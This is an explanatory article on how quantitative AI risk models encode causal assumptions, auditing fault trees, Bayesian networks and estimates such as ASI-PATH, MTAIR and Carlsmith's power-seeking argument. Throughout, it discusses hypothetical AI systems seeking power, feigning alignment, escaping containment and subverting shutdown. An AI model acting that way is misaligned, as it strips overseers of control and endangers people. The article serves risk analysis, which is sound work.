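# Checking the causal assumptions in quantitative models of AI risk

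## What is a quantitative AI risk model, and what does its structure assume?

A quantitative AI risk model is a diagram of the events that could lead from an AI system to some harm, with a probability for each event and a rule for combining the probabilities into one figure. The harm might be a cyberattack on a power grid, an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, or a general loss of human control over AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building and risk estimation. In scenario building, the modeller lays out the causal steps between a hazard and a harm. This settles the model's structure, meaning which events it includes and which of them may influence which others. In risk estimation, the modeller supplies the parameters, which are the probability of each step given the steps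 before it and the amount of damage that follows.

The technique comes from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of these diagrams to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex machine. Reactor engineers could look up how often a given kind of pump fails. AI risk modelers have no record of the catastrophe they are modeling and few records of the steps that would lead to it, so they rely on judgment for most of the numbers and nearly all of the diagram.

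Regulators have nonetheless begun to ask for such assessments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for systemic risk modelling, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose how they address severe harms. As Jackson and colleagues explain, a capability test score doesn't give the probability or the size of a harm, and applying a threshold such as SB 53's (more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) requires both.

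### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B among the cases in which A happens. Suppose that 100 attackers set out to break into a company, and that each needs working malware and an employee's password. Fifty of them manage to write the malware, and 34 of those fifty also trick an employee out of a password. The probability of the malware is 0.5, the probability of the password given the malware is 34/50, or 0.68, and the product is 0.34, which is what a plain count of the 34 attackers would give. If 17 of the 34 then escape detection, a third factor of 0.5 brings the figure down to 0.17. In general,

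P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and the pattern continues for as many events as one likes. This is the chain rule. It is an identity: each count in a denominator cancels the same count in the numerator before it, so the equation holds for any events whatever, related or unrelated, in whatever order the modeller takes them. No discovery about AI could make it false.

A modeller can go wrong by writing P(B) where the rule requires P(B given A). Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, credits the rule with making sure that an analysis accounts for dependencies properly, but it does so only if the modeller has the conditional probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of six conditions, and each probability must be conditional on all the earlier conditions. Touzet and colleagues quote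 a shorter formula from Wisakanto and colleagues: P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse). The last factor doesn't also need to be conditional on the capability existing, because a capability can't be misused unless it exists. The formula is therefore exact for harm through misuse, but it excludes harm from a system that nobody misuses, whatever values the three factors take.

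Models that multiply in this way are conjunctive, meaning that the catastrophe requires all of several conditions, so its probability can't exceed that of the least likely one. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the probability can't be lower than that of the most likely one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes both as simplifications. Mixed models, which need a diagram, combine the two. In the entry's example, disaster follows if conditions 1 and 2 both hold or if condition 3 holds.

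### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree works backwards from one bad outcome, called the top event. The analyst asks what would have to happen for it to occur and joins the answers with AND gates (all the inputs must occur) and OR gates (at least one must). The chain rule gives the probability for an AND gate. The probability for an OR gate with two inputs is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because P(A) + P(B) counts twice the cases where both inputs occur.

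The choice of gate can matter far more than the numbers. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight OR AI-driven micro-targeting OR amplification by a platform's algorithms, with no brackets to show how the conditions group. To illustrate, we can assign each condition an invented probability of 0.2 and treat the four as independent. If the fakes and the oversight failure form one route, while targeting and amplification are each sufficient alone, the top event has probability 0.39. If the campaign needs the fakes, the oversight failure and at least one of targeting or amplification, the probability is 0.014, lower by a factor of 27 with the same inputs.

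*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives a rule that helps to choose between such readings. Each input to an OR gate should be a more specific version of the output, as "valve closed through human error" is a more specific version of "valve closed". If an input is instead a cause of the output, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate. Amplified content is a possible cause of a destabilised election but hardly a version of one, so the rule supports the reading with the lower figure.

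Event trees instead run forwards in time from an initiating event, splitting at each later question, usually into yes and no. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The tree then splits on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The chain rule gives the probability of each path from the start to an ending. Reactor analysts use both kinds of tree together. In the method that NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes, each branching in the event tree stands for a plant system that has to respond, and analysts use a fault tree to work out how that system could fail. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. They can add these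 frequencies because no accident can follow two paths through the tree at once.

An event tree can represent any dependence between events, because the probability of each branch can depend on the events before it. But three yes-or-no events need seven probabilities and ten need 1,023, which is more than any panel of experts will estimate.

The Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised, reduces this burden. It consists of events joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. An event's parents are the events with arrows pointing directly to it, and a table gives the event's probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes. The probability of any full set of outcomes is the product of each outcome's probability given the outcomes of its parents. For ten yes-or-no events with at most two parents each, 35 probabilities are enough. *Graphical Models for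 Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) gives an example in which the season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether the pavement is slippery.

That product resembles the chain rule but is shorter, because each factor conditions only on the event's parents and drops all the other earlier events. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* gives both products. The longer one follows from the chain rule, and the shorter one equals it only because of the independence assumptions in the network.

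### What a missing arrow claims

Two events are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Pearl's garden diagram has no arrow from season to slipperiness. Omitting it amounts to claiming that, once we know whether the pavement is wet, knowing the season does not help predict whether it is slippery. This claim is false on a street lined with trees, because autumn leaves are slippery even when dry, so the diagram would need that arrow.

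This is why an audit spends more time on the arrows missing from a diagram than on those drawn. Pearl writes in *Causal inference in statistics* that causal assumptions lie "not in the links but, rather, in the missing links". Drawing an arrow allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero, whereas omitting one assumes there is no influence. Similarly, a dashed double arrow marks a possible correlation between unmeasured background factors, and omitting it assumes they are uncorrelated. Touzet and colleagues list the graph itself among the drawbacks of Bayesian networks, because it is a strong assumption that is hard to validate in full.

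Suppose an AI system gives half of attackers a capability C. An attacker with C has a 0.8 probability of writing the malware (A) and a 0.8 probability of getting the password (B). Without C, each probability is 0.2. The network for this example has arrows from C to A and from C to B, but no arrow between A and B.

Each step on its own succeeds half the time: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A modeller who sees only these two figures and assumes independence multiplies them and gets 0.25. The network gives

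P(A and B) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34.

Of the 100 attackers from before, 50 have the capability. Of these, 40 write the malware and 32 also get the password. Of the 50 without the capability, 10 write the malware and 2 also get the password. The conditional probability of 0.68 also follows from the network. Of the 50 attackers who write the malware, 40 have the capability, so the chance that one of them also gets the password is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Multiplying is valid, and the chain rule gives 0.34 when the second factor is 0.68 instead of 0.5.

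Here C is a common cause. Once C is known, A and B are independent; while it is unknown, they rise and fall together. The gap between the two calculations widens quickly as an attack acquires more steps of the same kind:

| Steps that must all succeed | With the shared capability | Assuming independence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.031 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.00098 | 55 |

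The error has the opposite sign in a disjunctive model, where either step alone is enough for the harm. The network would then give a probability of 0.66, while assuming independence would give 0.75. Ignoring a common cause of this sort therefore makes conjunctive models understate the risk and disjunctive models overstate it.

The network also assumes that success at A doesn't make B harder. If the malware left traces that alerted the staff, B would be harder, and 0.34 would be too high.

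### Three kinds of dependence

"Dependence" can mean dependence between events in the world, between a modeller's uncertain parameters, or between the opinions of different experts. People who discuss risk models often confuse these, partly because the arithmetic can be the same.

The network above shows dependence between events. Attackers who succeed at one step tend to succeed at the other, because only some attackers have the capability.

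Dependence between parameters concerns what the modeller knows. In a second version of the example, all attackers are alike and the two steps are independent for each of them. Both steps have the same chance of success, which the modeller thinks is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The expected probability of succeeding at both is the average of 0.64 and 0.04, which is again 0.34. But while about 34 in every 100 attackers will get through if capability varies between them, either about 64 or about 4 will if the modeller is unsure of a common rate, and watching a few dozen attacks would show which.

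Reactor analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, attributes it to failure data for identical or similar components, which may come from a common source. If the data understate the failure rate of one valve, they also understate the rate for an identical valve. NRC guidance on the treatment of uncertainty highlights the effect on the mean. In the example, an analyst who averages first and then multiplies gets 0.25, but the correct mean is 0.34.

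Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption rarely justified. They also see why modellers make it, since five parameters have ten pairwise correlations, ten parameters have 45, and nobody has measured these correlations. As an example of dependence, they say that an AI model good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. This is at least as much an example of dependence between events, because it describes how abilities occur together in AI systems, regardless of what anyone knows about them.

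Dependence between experts means that the errors of the people a modeller consults are correlated. Touzet and colleagues warn that a recent, much-publicised failure can lead an expert to overrate similar events, and they recommend diverse panels to average out individual biases. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of ten experts is about as reliable as the mean of two independent ones. Agreement that comes from shared errors also does not show whether the steps of an attack are related. Ten experts who have read the same reports may all wrongly believe that the steps are independent.

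When two events share a cause in the world, the modeller needs to add that cause to the diagram as another event. If two parameters rest on the same data, the modeller can draw one value for both in each run of a simulation. Neither step addresses the dependence between experts who all learned from the same source.

### The faults an audit looks for

Even in the nuclear industry, analysts check a model's parameters more thoroughly than its structure. The NRC guidance distinguishes uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about the model and about its completeness, and describes the methods for parameters as fairly mature. When analysts are unsure about the model itself, they typically choose one approach and proceed with it. An audit of structure looks for seven faults.

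1. A missing pathway is a route to harm that the diagram omits, and so treats as impossible. Jackson and colleagues report a worry among the experts at their workshop that many current methods amount to lower bounds for this reason. The bound holds only if the included pathways have sound numbers; a model can omit half the routes and still overstate the total.

2. A missing common cause leaves events looking independent when one factor drives them all. Paté-Cornell's standard case is the earthquake, which shakes every part of a building at once and defeats the backup along with the system it was backing up.

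3. An arrow may point in the wrong direction, and data from observation alone may not reveal it. Suppose that attackers acquire the capability by writing malware, so that the arrows run from A to C to B. With suitable tables this network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) notes that graphs which entail the same conditional independences cannot be told apart by those independences in observational data. They part company when somebody acts. Preventing the malware leaves success with the password at 0.5 in the original network and cuts it to 0.32 in the other.

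4. Overlapping events cause trouble when a modeller adds their probabilities as though they could never happen together. Adding A and B in the worked example gives 1.0, a certainty that at least one step succeeds, where the true figure is 0.66.

5. Incoherent numbers cannot all be true together. If B has probability 0.68 given A and 0.32 without A, its overall probability must lie between those values, whatever the probability of A. An expert who also puts B at 0.7 has contradicted herself. Each of the three answers may look reasonable alone, which is why the fault survives a reading that takes them one at a time.

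6. Double counting lets one piece of evidence or one mechanism affect the result more than once, as if it were several. A modeller sees a strong benchmark score and raises the probability of the capability. If she then raises the success rates of both steps because of the same score, she has counted it again, since the arrows from C already carry its effect to A and B.

7. The wrong order in time can spoil a model in which every event is correctly named. Vesely and colleagues tell of a Civil War general who sent an officer three successive messages, each amending the last. All three messengers got through, in the wrong order, and the battle suffered for it. The chain rule itself is indifferent to order, but the people who supply the numbers are not. Asked how likely an attack is to succeed and then how likely the defenders are to repair the flaw, an expert will picture an unrepaired target.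 If the repair usually comes first, the answer describes a situation that seldom arises.

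## How did the builders of catastrophe models choose their causal links?

Modellers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to infer causes, so the arrows and gates in their diagrams come from other sources. Some modellers took their causal links from published arguments, some from disputes among researchers, and some from a classification of what AI systems can do. One used a language model to extract them from other people's essays. The source of a link affects which faults it is likely to have.

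### ASI-PATH, a fault tree from published arguments

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH for one scenario. In this scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. The seed AI sets off a takeoff, a succession of ever more intelligent systems that ends in an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

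The top event needs an ASI with that advantage AND unsafe actions on its part. Each of these needs three further conditions, so six must hold together:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people create a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

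Three of the conditions have branches below them: the creation of a seed AI, the failure of containment, and the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. A seed AI can be a novel design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else. The novel designs include a general AI at about human level, a specialist that is weak at most things but good at AI research, and a partial imitation of the brain. Brain emulation requires somebody to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form, and run it.

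Barrett and Baum took this structure from the literature and cite a source for most of it. The support varies a good deal from link to link.

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce superintelligence | Cited arguments on both sides |
| The kinds of seed AI | Mostly one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book |
| An AI might make its own goals safe | Hall and Waser argue for it; Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky against |
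| Nobody could deter an ASI that has the advantage | An argument of Bostrom's |
| An earlier seed AI means a slower takeoff | Arguments from the slower hardware and poorer software of an earlier date |
| Confinement affects whether the AI escapes | True by definition, since confinement is a form of containment |
| Review boards restrain some designs more than others | The modellers' own suggestion, introduced with "perhaps" |

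Apart from the definition, all of these rest on argument alone, which was hard to avoid in 2017. Barrett and Baum gave a node to each published reason for hope, so the number of conditions in the tree depends partly on how many such reasons people had published. If Hall and Waser had never suggested that an AI might make its own goals safe, the tree might have five conditions, and anyone multiplying their probabilities would have one fewer factor below 1.

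Barrett and Baum also describe the containment branch in two contradictory ways. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the measures for containing a superintelligence fail, which is an OR gate. They then restate this as an AI that takes off *and* that nothing contains, which is an AND gate. Only the AND gate fits their definition of containment, because an AI gains no advantage if it never takes off or if it takes off but stays contained. If each safeguard has an invented failure probability of 0.5 and the two are independent, the AND gate gives 0.25 and the OR gate 0.75. Containment failure is one of six conditions that must all hold, so with these numbers and the other factors unchanged, using the OR gate would triple the estimate for the whole catastrophe.

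Another problem is the speed of takeoff, which the tree places under containment. A hard takeoff is too fast for anyone to intervene in, while a soft one leaves time. But Barrett and Baum also note that one of the two main approaches to safe goals, shaping them by reward and punishment as the AI develops, works only in a soft takeoff. Speed is therefore a common cause of failure in both halves of the tree, but no link joins them. The date of the seed AI is another common cause, since they say an earlier date makes containment easier but leaves less time to design safe goals. Ignoring speed understates the risk, because speed makes the two failures rise and fall together, while ignoring the date overstates it, because the date pushes them in opposite directions. Without an estimate of both effects, nobody can tell whether the tree understates or overstates the risk overall.

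Barrett and Baum were more candid about goal safety. They found no consensus on what it requires, and they drew that branch twice. One version sorts failures by approach and by type, such as a flaw in the theory or a fault in the implementation. The other sorts them by safety measure, with four kinds that developers could build in before launch and a group that people could take during takeoff. Barrett and Baum wrote "AND/OR?" on two gates, where reactor analysts would usually settle on one structure. An AND gate means that any one measure is enough, because goal safety fails only if all of them fail, while an OR gate means that every measure is necessary.

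Suppose each of the four pre-launch measures fails with probability 0.5, the takeoff measures as a group fail with probability 0.5, and all these failures are independent.

| Gate among the pre-launch measures | Gate between pre-launch and takeoff measures | Probability that goal safety fails |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.03 |
| OR | AND | 0.47 |
| AND | OR | 0.53 |
| OR | OR | 0.97 |

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination a probability. With equal weights, the estimated probability of failure is 0.5, although failure is unlikely under one combination and almost certain under another. More careful estimates of the individual measures would hardly help a modeller who doesn't know which combination applies.

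The tree has catch-all nodes for missing pathways, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", each with a probability to be estimated. Nobody has a basis for estimating those probabilities, but the nodes at least make the gaps visible. The top of the tree has no catch-all, so the model leaves out catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse or by many ordinary systems that people gradually stop controlling. It also leaves out the loss of control itself, since Barrett and Baum assume for the purposes of the paper that an ASI with a decisive advantage is not in itself a catastrophe. They left every probability to future research.

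### MTAIR, a map of disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) began with a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, which showed the main hypotheses in debates about AI risk and where researchers disagreed. A larger team set out to extend it, and Davidmanheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, introduced the result as a series of eight posts. The extended map centres on what the team call high-level machine intelligence, a precursor to transformative AI, meaning AI with a very large effect on society.

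The map consists of modules, each containing its own network. The input modules cover progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI methods, and the race among developers. They feed modules on the possible paths to high-level machine intelligence, on how suddenly its abilities might grow, and on learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system pursuing goals of its own. Separate modules represent safety research agendas and their effects on the rest of the map. The map ends in two kinds of failure. In one, a misaligned AI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and causes an existential catastrophe. The other, "loss of control", covers gradual failures in which nobody seizes such an advantage. ASI-PATH does not include this second route.

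The team based the structure on a literature review, their own understanding and comments from researchers outside the project. They also used the posts to elicit expert opinion, asking readers to point out cruxes missing from the map. The posts drew few comments on the Alignment Forum, where the page for Davidmanheim's series shows 26 across all eight posts and none on the one about failure modes. The lack of objections there is only weak evidence that the failure modes are complete.

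Choosing nodes by disagreement can expose evidence that two questions share. Arguments by analogy, for instance from human evolution, are relevant both to when advanced AI will arrive and to how quickly it will improve. MTAIR gives these analogies their own module, which influences both questions. A modeller who estimated the two separately could easily miss the connection. However, a proposition everyone accepts never becomes a crux, so it is unlikely to get a node even if it is false.

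At first the map had no numbers, and in 2021 the team described the quantitative part as still largely in planning. They built the diagrams in Analytica, a program for decision models, and intended to add data and expert estimates that users could replace with their own. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes an initial implementation that can take probabilities, and a model with expert estimates followed in 2023. The team stressed that both the values and the connections between nodes were open to dispute. They also warned that an arrow in the map means only that information about one node changes the estimate for another, not necessarily that one causes the other.

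### Extracting a network from an essay

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis by Meyer (2025), uses language models to draw the diagram. The program turns an essay or paper about AI risk into a Bayesian network.

The chapter *AMTAIR* describes how the program of the same name turns a text into a network. Once the text has been cleaned, a language model looks for claims and for phrases such as "leads to" or "depends on", and records which claims influence which in ArgDown, a plain-text notation for argument maps. The program then generates a question for every probability the structure needs, and the language model answers from the text. Ordinary code checks that the arrows form no loop, fills in the probability tables and draws the network. Because the structure comes first, an expert can correct it before anyone argues about the numbers.

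One of Meyer's own examples shows what can go wrong at the first step. In a short passage, artificial general intelligence leads to an intelligence explosion, which could produce systems that seek power, and such behaviour threatens humanity "without solved alignment". The network he gives for it is a single chain from general intelligence to intelligence explosion to power-seeking to existential risk. The extraction leaves out alignment, the one condition in the passage that would avert the outcome.

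In the second step, the program has to choose probabilities that the text doesn't specify. Meyer tests it on a version of the garden example, in which "when it rains, we usually don't run the sprinkler". The program sets the probability of the sprinkler running in the rain at 0.01, but the sentence would be equally true of a household that ran it on one wet day in ten. When the text contains no information about a probability, the program follows the principle of maximum entropy and chooses the value that requires the fewest assumptions, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no event. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but in a chain of four events that must all occur, four defaults of 0.5 give 0.06. Describing the same route in two steps would give 0.25, so the result depends on how many steps the writer happens to use.

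To check the accuracy of the program's extractions, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer independently extracted the structure of two papers by hand, according to the thesis's *Preface*. One was Carlsmith's report, which suits the method unusually well because it already has explicit premises with probabilities attached, as the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* points out. The other was a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on near-term AI, which discusses several causal pathways, according to the *Bucknall Case Study*. Comparison with a careful human reader can catch a dropped condition, but it can't supply a correct answer because reasonable experts disagree about the fundamental structure of an argument, as Meyer writes in *The Validation Frontier*. Repeated runs on the same text may also give slightly different networks. Meyer concludes that the program recovers Carlsmith's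 argument "with reasonable fidelity", but calls the validation preliminary.

Even a perfectly faithful extraction can contain false links, because it reproduces the author's mistakes, such as a wrong belief that an intelligence explosion leads to power-seeking. Extraction also adds claims that the author never made. A missing arrow in a Bayesian network represents an independence, but an author who doesn't mention a connection between two events may not have thought about it. Meyer lists implicit assumptions and correlations among the program's weak points. A better language model could recover more of what a text implies, but it couldn't use the text to settle a question that the author never considered.

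Extraction can put two authors' arguments in the same form, so that a reader can see whether they disagree about a number or about the diagram. Meyer expects such comparisons to show that experts who give very different probabilities still use much of the same causal structure. Even if they do, their agreement would be weak evidence that the structure is correct, because writers on AI risk read and cite one another.

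### A taxonomy in place of a single story

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system under assessment. Their concern is that assessors keep returning to the same familiar dangers, so they supply a taxonomy to work through. It has four broad categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
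- affordances, meaning whatever lets the system act on its surroundings, such as internet access;
- impact domains, where the harm falls, such as public institutions or a person's physical health.

Four more levels below these narrow down to individual hazards. The upper levels come from general reasoning about how an intelligent system interacts with the world. The lower ones include known failures from literature and practice, and assessors add their own with help from incident databases, catalogues of attack techniques, experts or a language model.

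To find the hazards, an assessor takes each aspect of the system in turn, imagines it at its highest plausible level with everything else fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The assessor considers both competence (the system succeeds at something harmful) and incompetence (it fails at something people rely on). The assessor then traces the pathway between the aspect and the harm. Forward chaining follows the consequences of an aspect, for example from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a security flaw, to a failure of critical infrastructure, to harm to society. Backward chaining starts at the harm and looks for what it would need. In one example, mass manipulation requires advanced psychological modelling, which requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. But mass manipulation might also work through a large volume of crude messages, and an assessor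 who stops at one backward chain will miss that route.

Holding everything else fixed fits poorly with how AI develops, since a new model usually improves in many respects at once. Wisakanto and colleagues recognize that aspects interact and provide a matrix for examining them in pairs, but only their more demanding protocols require it. A developer who chooses a shallow protocol gets separate chains, and the diagram doesn't connect them even if the same capability starts twenty of them. Assessors may build a Bayesian network for such clusters, but the framework doesn't require one.

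To assess likelihood, assessors estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it and place the result in a band, from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. The three-factor formula of capability, misuse and harm is the authors' simplified illustration of this stage. It excludes harm without misuse, so an assessor who used it as a template would omit the hazards of incompetence identified in the earlier stages.

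The report card then gives each group of aspects the highest risk level among its scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that milder scenarios would not dilute a severe one. It also suits a taxonomy whose categories overlap, because adding overlapping scenarios would count some harms twice. But the maximum does not account for the number of scenarios. If thirty independent scenarios of equal severity each have a 2% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is about 45%, yet they would get the same rating as a single scenario at 2%. The maximum is also biased upwards. When a team still disagrees after discussion, the framework uses the highest well-justified estimate, and the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. A regulator could use the card to decide where to look first, but not to check whether a system stays below a limit on total risk.

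Even with a taxonomy, the modeler has to decide where a pathway starts. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses the pathway method for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, and draws a flowchart for each from an example scenario. Chin concedes that separating the hazard from other sources of risk is partly subjective, and where possible treats the AI model's capabilities as the hazard, which matches what developers already test. Starting with capabilities is convenient, but it can make a capability look like the origin of a harm that depends as much on who has access to the model.

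### A 2026 model of lost control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) uses a bowtie diagram, with the top event in the middle, threats on the left, consequences on the right, and barriers on the lines between them. The top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. The six threats are recursive self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals), the lock-in of bad values, subverted shutdown mechanisms, and malicious misuse. Each threat has a probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing when needed. The model multiplies these probabilities along each threat's line and adds the six products. The result is 12.4% with the central input values, and the simulation that varies those values gives a median of 12.8%.

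The links are based, often loosely, on literature including Carlsmith's report, expert surveys and policy reports. For several barriers, according to the notes, the cited work does not state the value directly and the range is an inference. A more serious problem is that the threats in the diagram can overlap. Adding the six products is valid only if no two threats can lead to the loss of control together, and the model assumes that their overlap is negligible. But in the notes, value lock-in is a subset of alignment failures, a heading that also covers deceptive alignment. An AI could also easily seek power, deceive its developers and disable its off switch in one episode.

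The shutdown threat, that the AI subverts its shutdown mechanisms, has the opposite defect. Its probability is 14%, and the barriers against it are a hardware failsafe, redundant kill switches and limits on computing power, which fail with probabilities of 0.65, 0.6 and 0.4. But if the AI has subverted the shutdown mechanisms, the first two barriers have failed by definition, and both factors should be 1. This path would then contribute 5.6% instead of 2.2%, and the total would rise from 12.4% to 15.9%. That is above the model's 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%, which is narrow because the simulation varies the numbers but not the diagram.

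On the right-hand side, the model multiplies each consequence's probability by a severity score of up to 10 and adds the results. The total, 1.85, is presented as the expected severity *given* that control is lost, and as a sign that mitigation works. But the stated formula includes the probability of losing control, and the total is low mostly because that probability is low. Without that factor, the central values give about 14, which is off the ten-point scale because the model adds six consequences that can all happen at once.

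### What each origin can justify

Causal links can also come from case studies. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) looks for factors that contributed to people losing control of systems with AI as one component. It uses a method from systems engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. The paper acknowledges that these cases differ from losing control of a frontier AI model, but the links come from real events.

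| Origin of a link | What it can justify | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Published argument (ASI-PATH, the 2026 bowtie) | Somebody has given a reason that others can examine | The strength of the link, or the absence of routes nobody has written about |
| Disputes and expert discussion (MTAIR) | Informed people think the point matters | Assumptions that the whole group shares |
| Taxonomy (Wisakanto and colleagues) | The assessor has looked under every heading | That a given chain would actually happen, or how the chains are connected |
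| Machine extraction (Meyer) | The author of the text asserted the link | That the author was right |
| Case studies | The mechanism has operated at least once | That it would operate in a much more capable system |

A workshop is a form of expert discussion, but its participants can also draw on their own work. A network defender can report from experience that stolen passwords usually precede a break-in, but can only offer an argument about superintelligence.

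Of these sources, a taxonomy best protects against missing a pathway, because it makes the assessor look in unfamiliar places. Case studies best support a link that has already been proposed. A builder could use both, and could use published arguments to explain why each link should hold. Combining models is less helpful than it seems, because many draw on the same few texts. ASI-PATH relies heavily on Bostrom's book, and both Meyer's main test case and many of the bowtie's inputs come from Carlsmith. TD_Pilditch, who built a Bayesian network of the risk from misaligned AI, likewise based most of its assumptions on existing estimates and analyses. If two such models contain the same link, treating them as two separate confirmations would count the same evidence twice.

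All five origins give the least support for leaving an arrow out. Researchers publish arguments that one thing leads to another, but seldom that two things are unrelated. A taxonomy lists aspects, and an accident report describes what did happen. As a result, most of the independence assumptions in these diagrams have no source, even though they can change an estimate by a large factor. The log in which Wisakanto and colleagues make assessors record their key assumptions would be a natural place to list each pair of events that the modeller left unconnected, with the reason.

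## Does multiplying the steps of one pathway give the right probability?

The best-known estimate that multiplies steps along a single pathway comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In this pathway, people build AI systems with flawed objectives, the systems seek power because power helps with almost any objective, and humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith broke the pathway into six premises and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. Critics have disputed many of the individual numbers and have also argued that the method lowers the estimate regardless of the facts.

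### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises are about APS systems, Carlsmith's term for AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if flawed objectives would not lead it to seek power in unintended ways on any input it would receive in use.

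The short names in the table are added for reference, and the quoted words are Carlsmith's. Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it will become "possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% | 52% |
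| Difficulty: practically PS-aligned systems will be "much harder to develop" than misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some deployed systems will "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", for example doing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: some of this will scale "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | 5.4% |
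| Catastrophe: this "will constitute an existential catastrophe", one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's arithmetic is correct, but he said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise. He also called the numbers unstable. His central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and low-end and high-end values for the premises gave totals of about 1% and 40%.

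In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Doubling the total by changing a single premise would require raising either difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to about 78%. Raising any other single premise to 100% would leave the total below 8%. He could also have doubled the total by raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh of its value.

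Carlsmith's appendix contains a shorter version with three premises: feasibility (65%), difficulty (35%), and a single step from deployment to catastrophe (20%). He gives the result as about 5%, but the exact product is 4.6%, which is slightly too low. Any future that satisfies all six premises of the longer version also satisfies these three, so the shorter version's probability can't be lower than the longer version's 5.1%. With the other two figures unchanged, the last would have to be at least 23%. The discrepancy comes from rounding, and Carlsmith warned that differences this small are noise. The appendix also restates the argument in terms of survival, but the figures there are 100% minus the originals, so they provide no separate check.

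### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The text also includes Carlsmith's replies.

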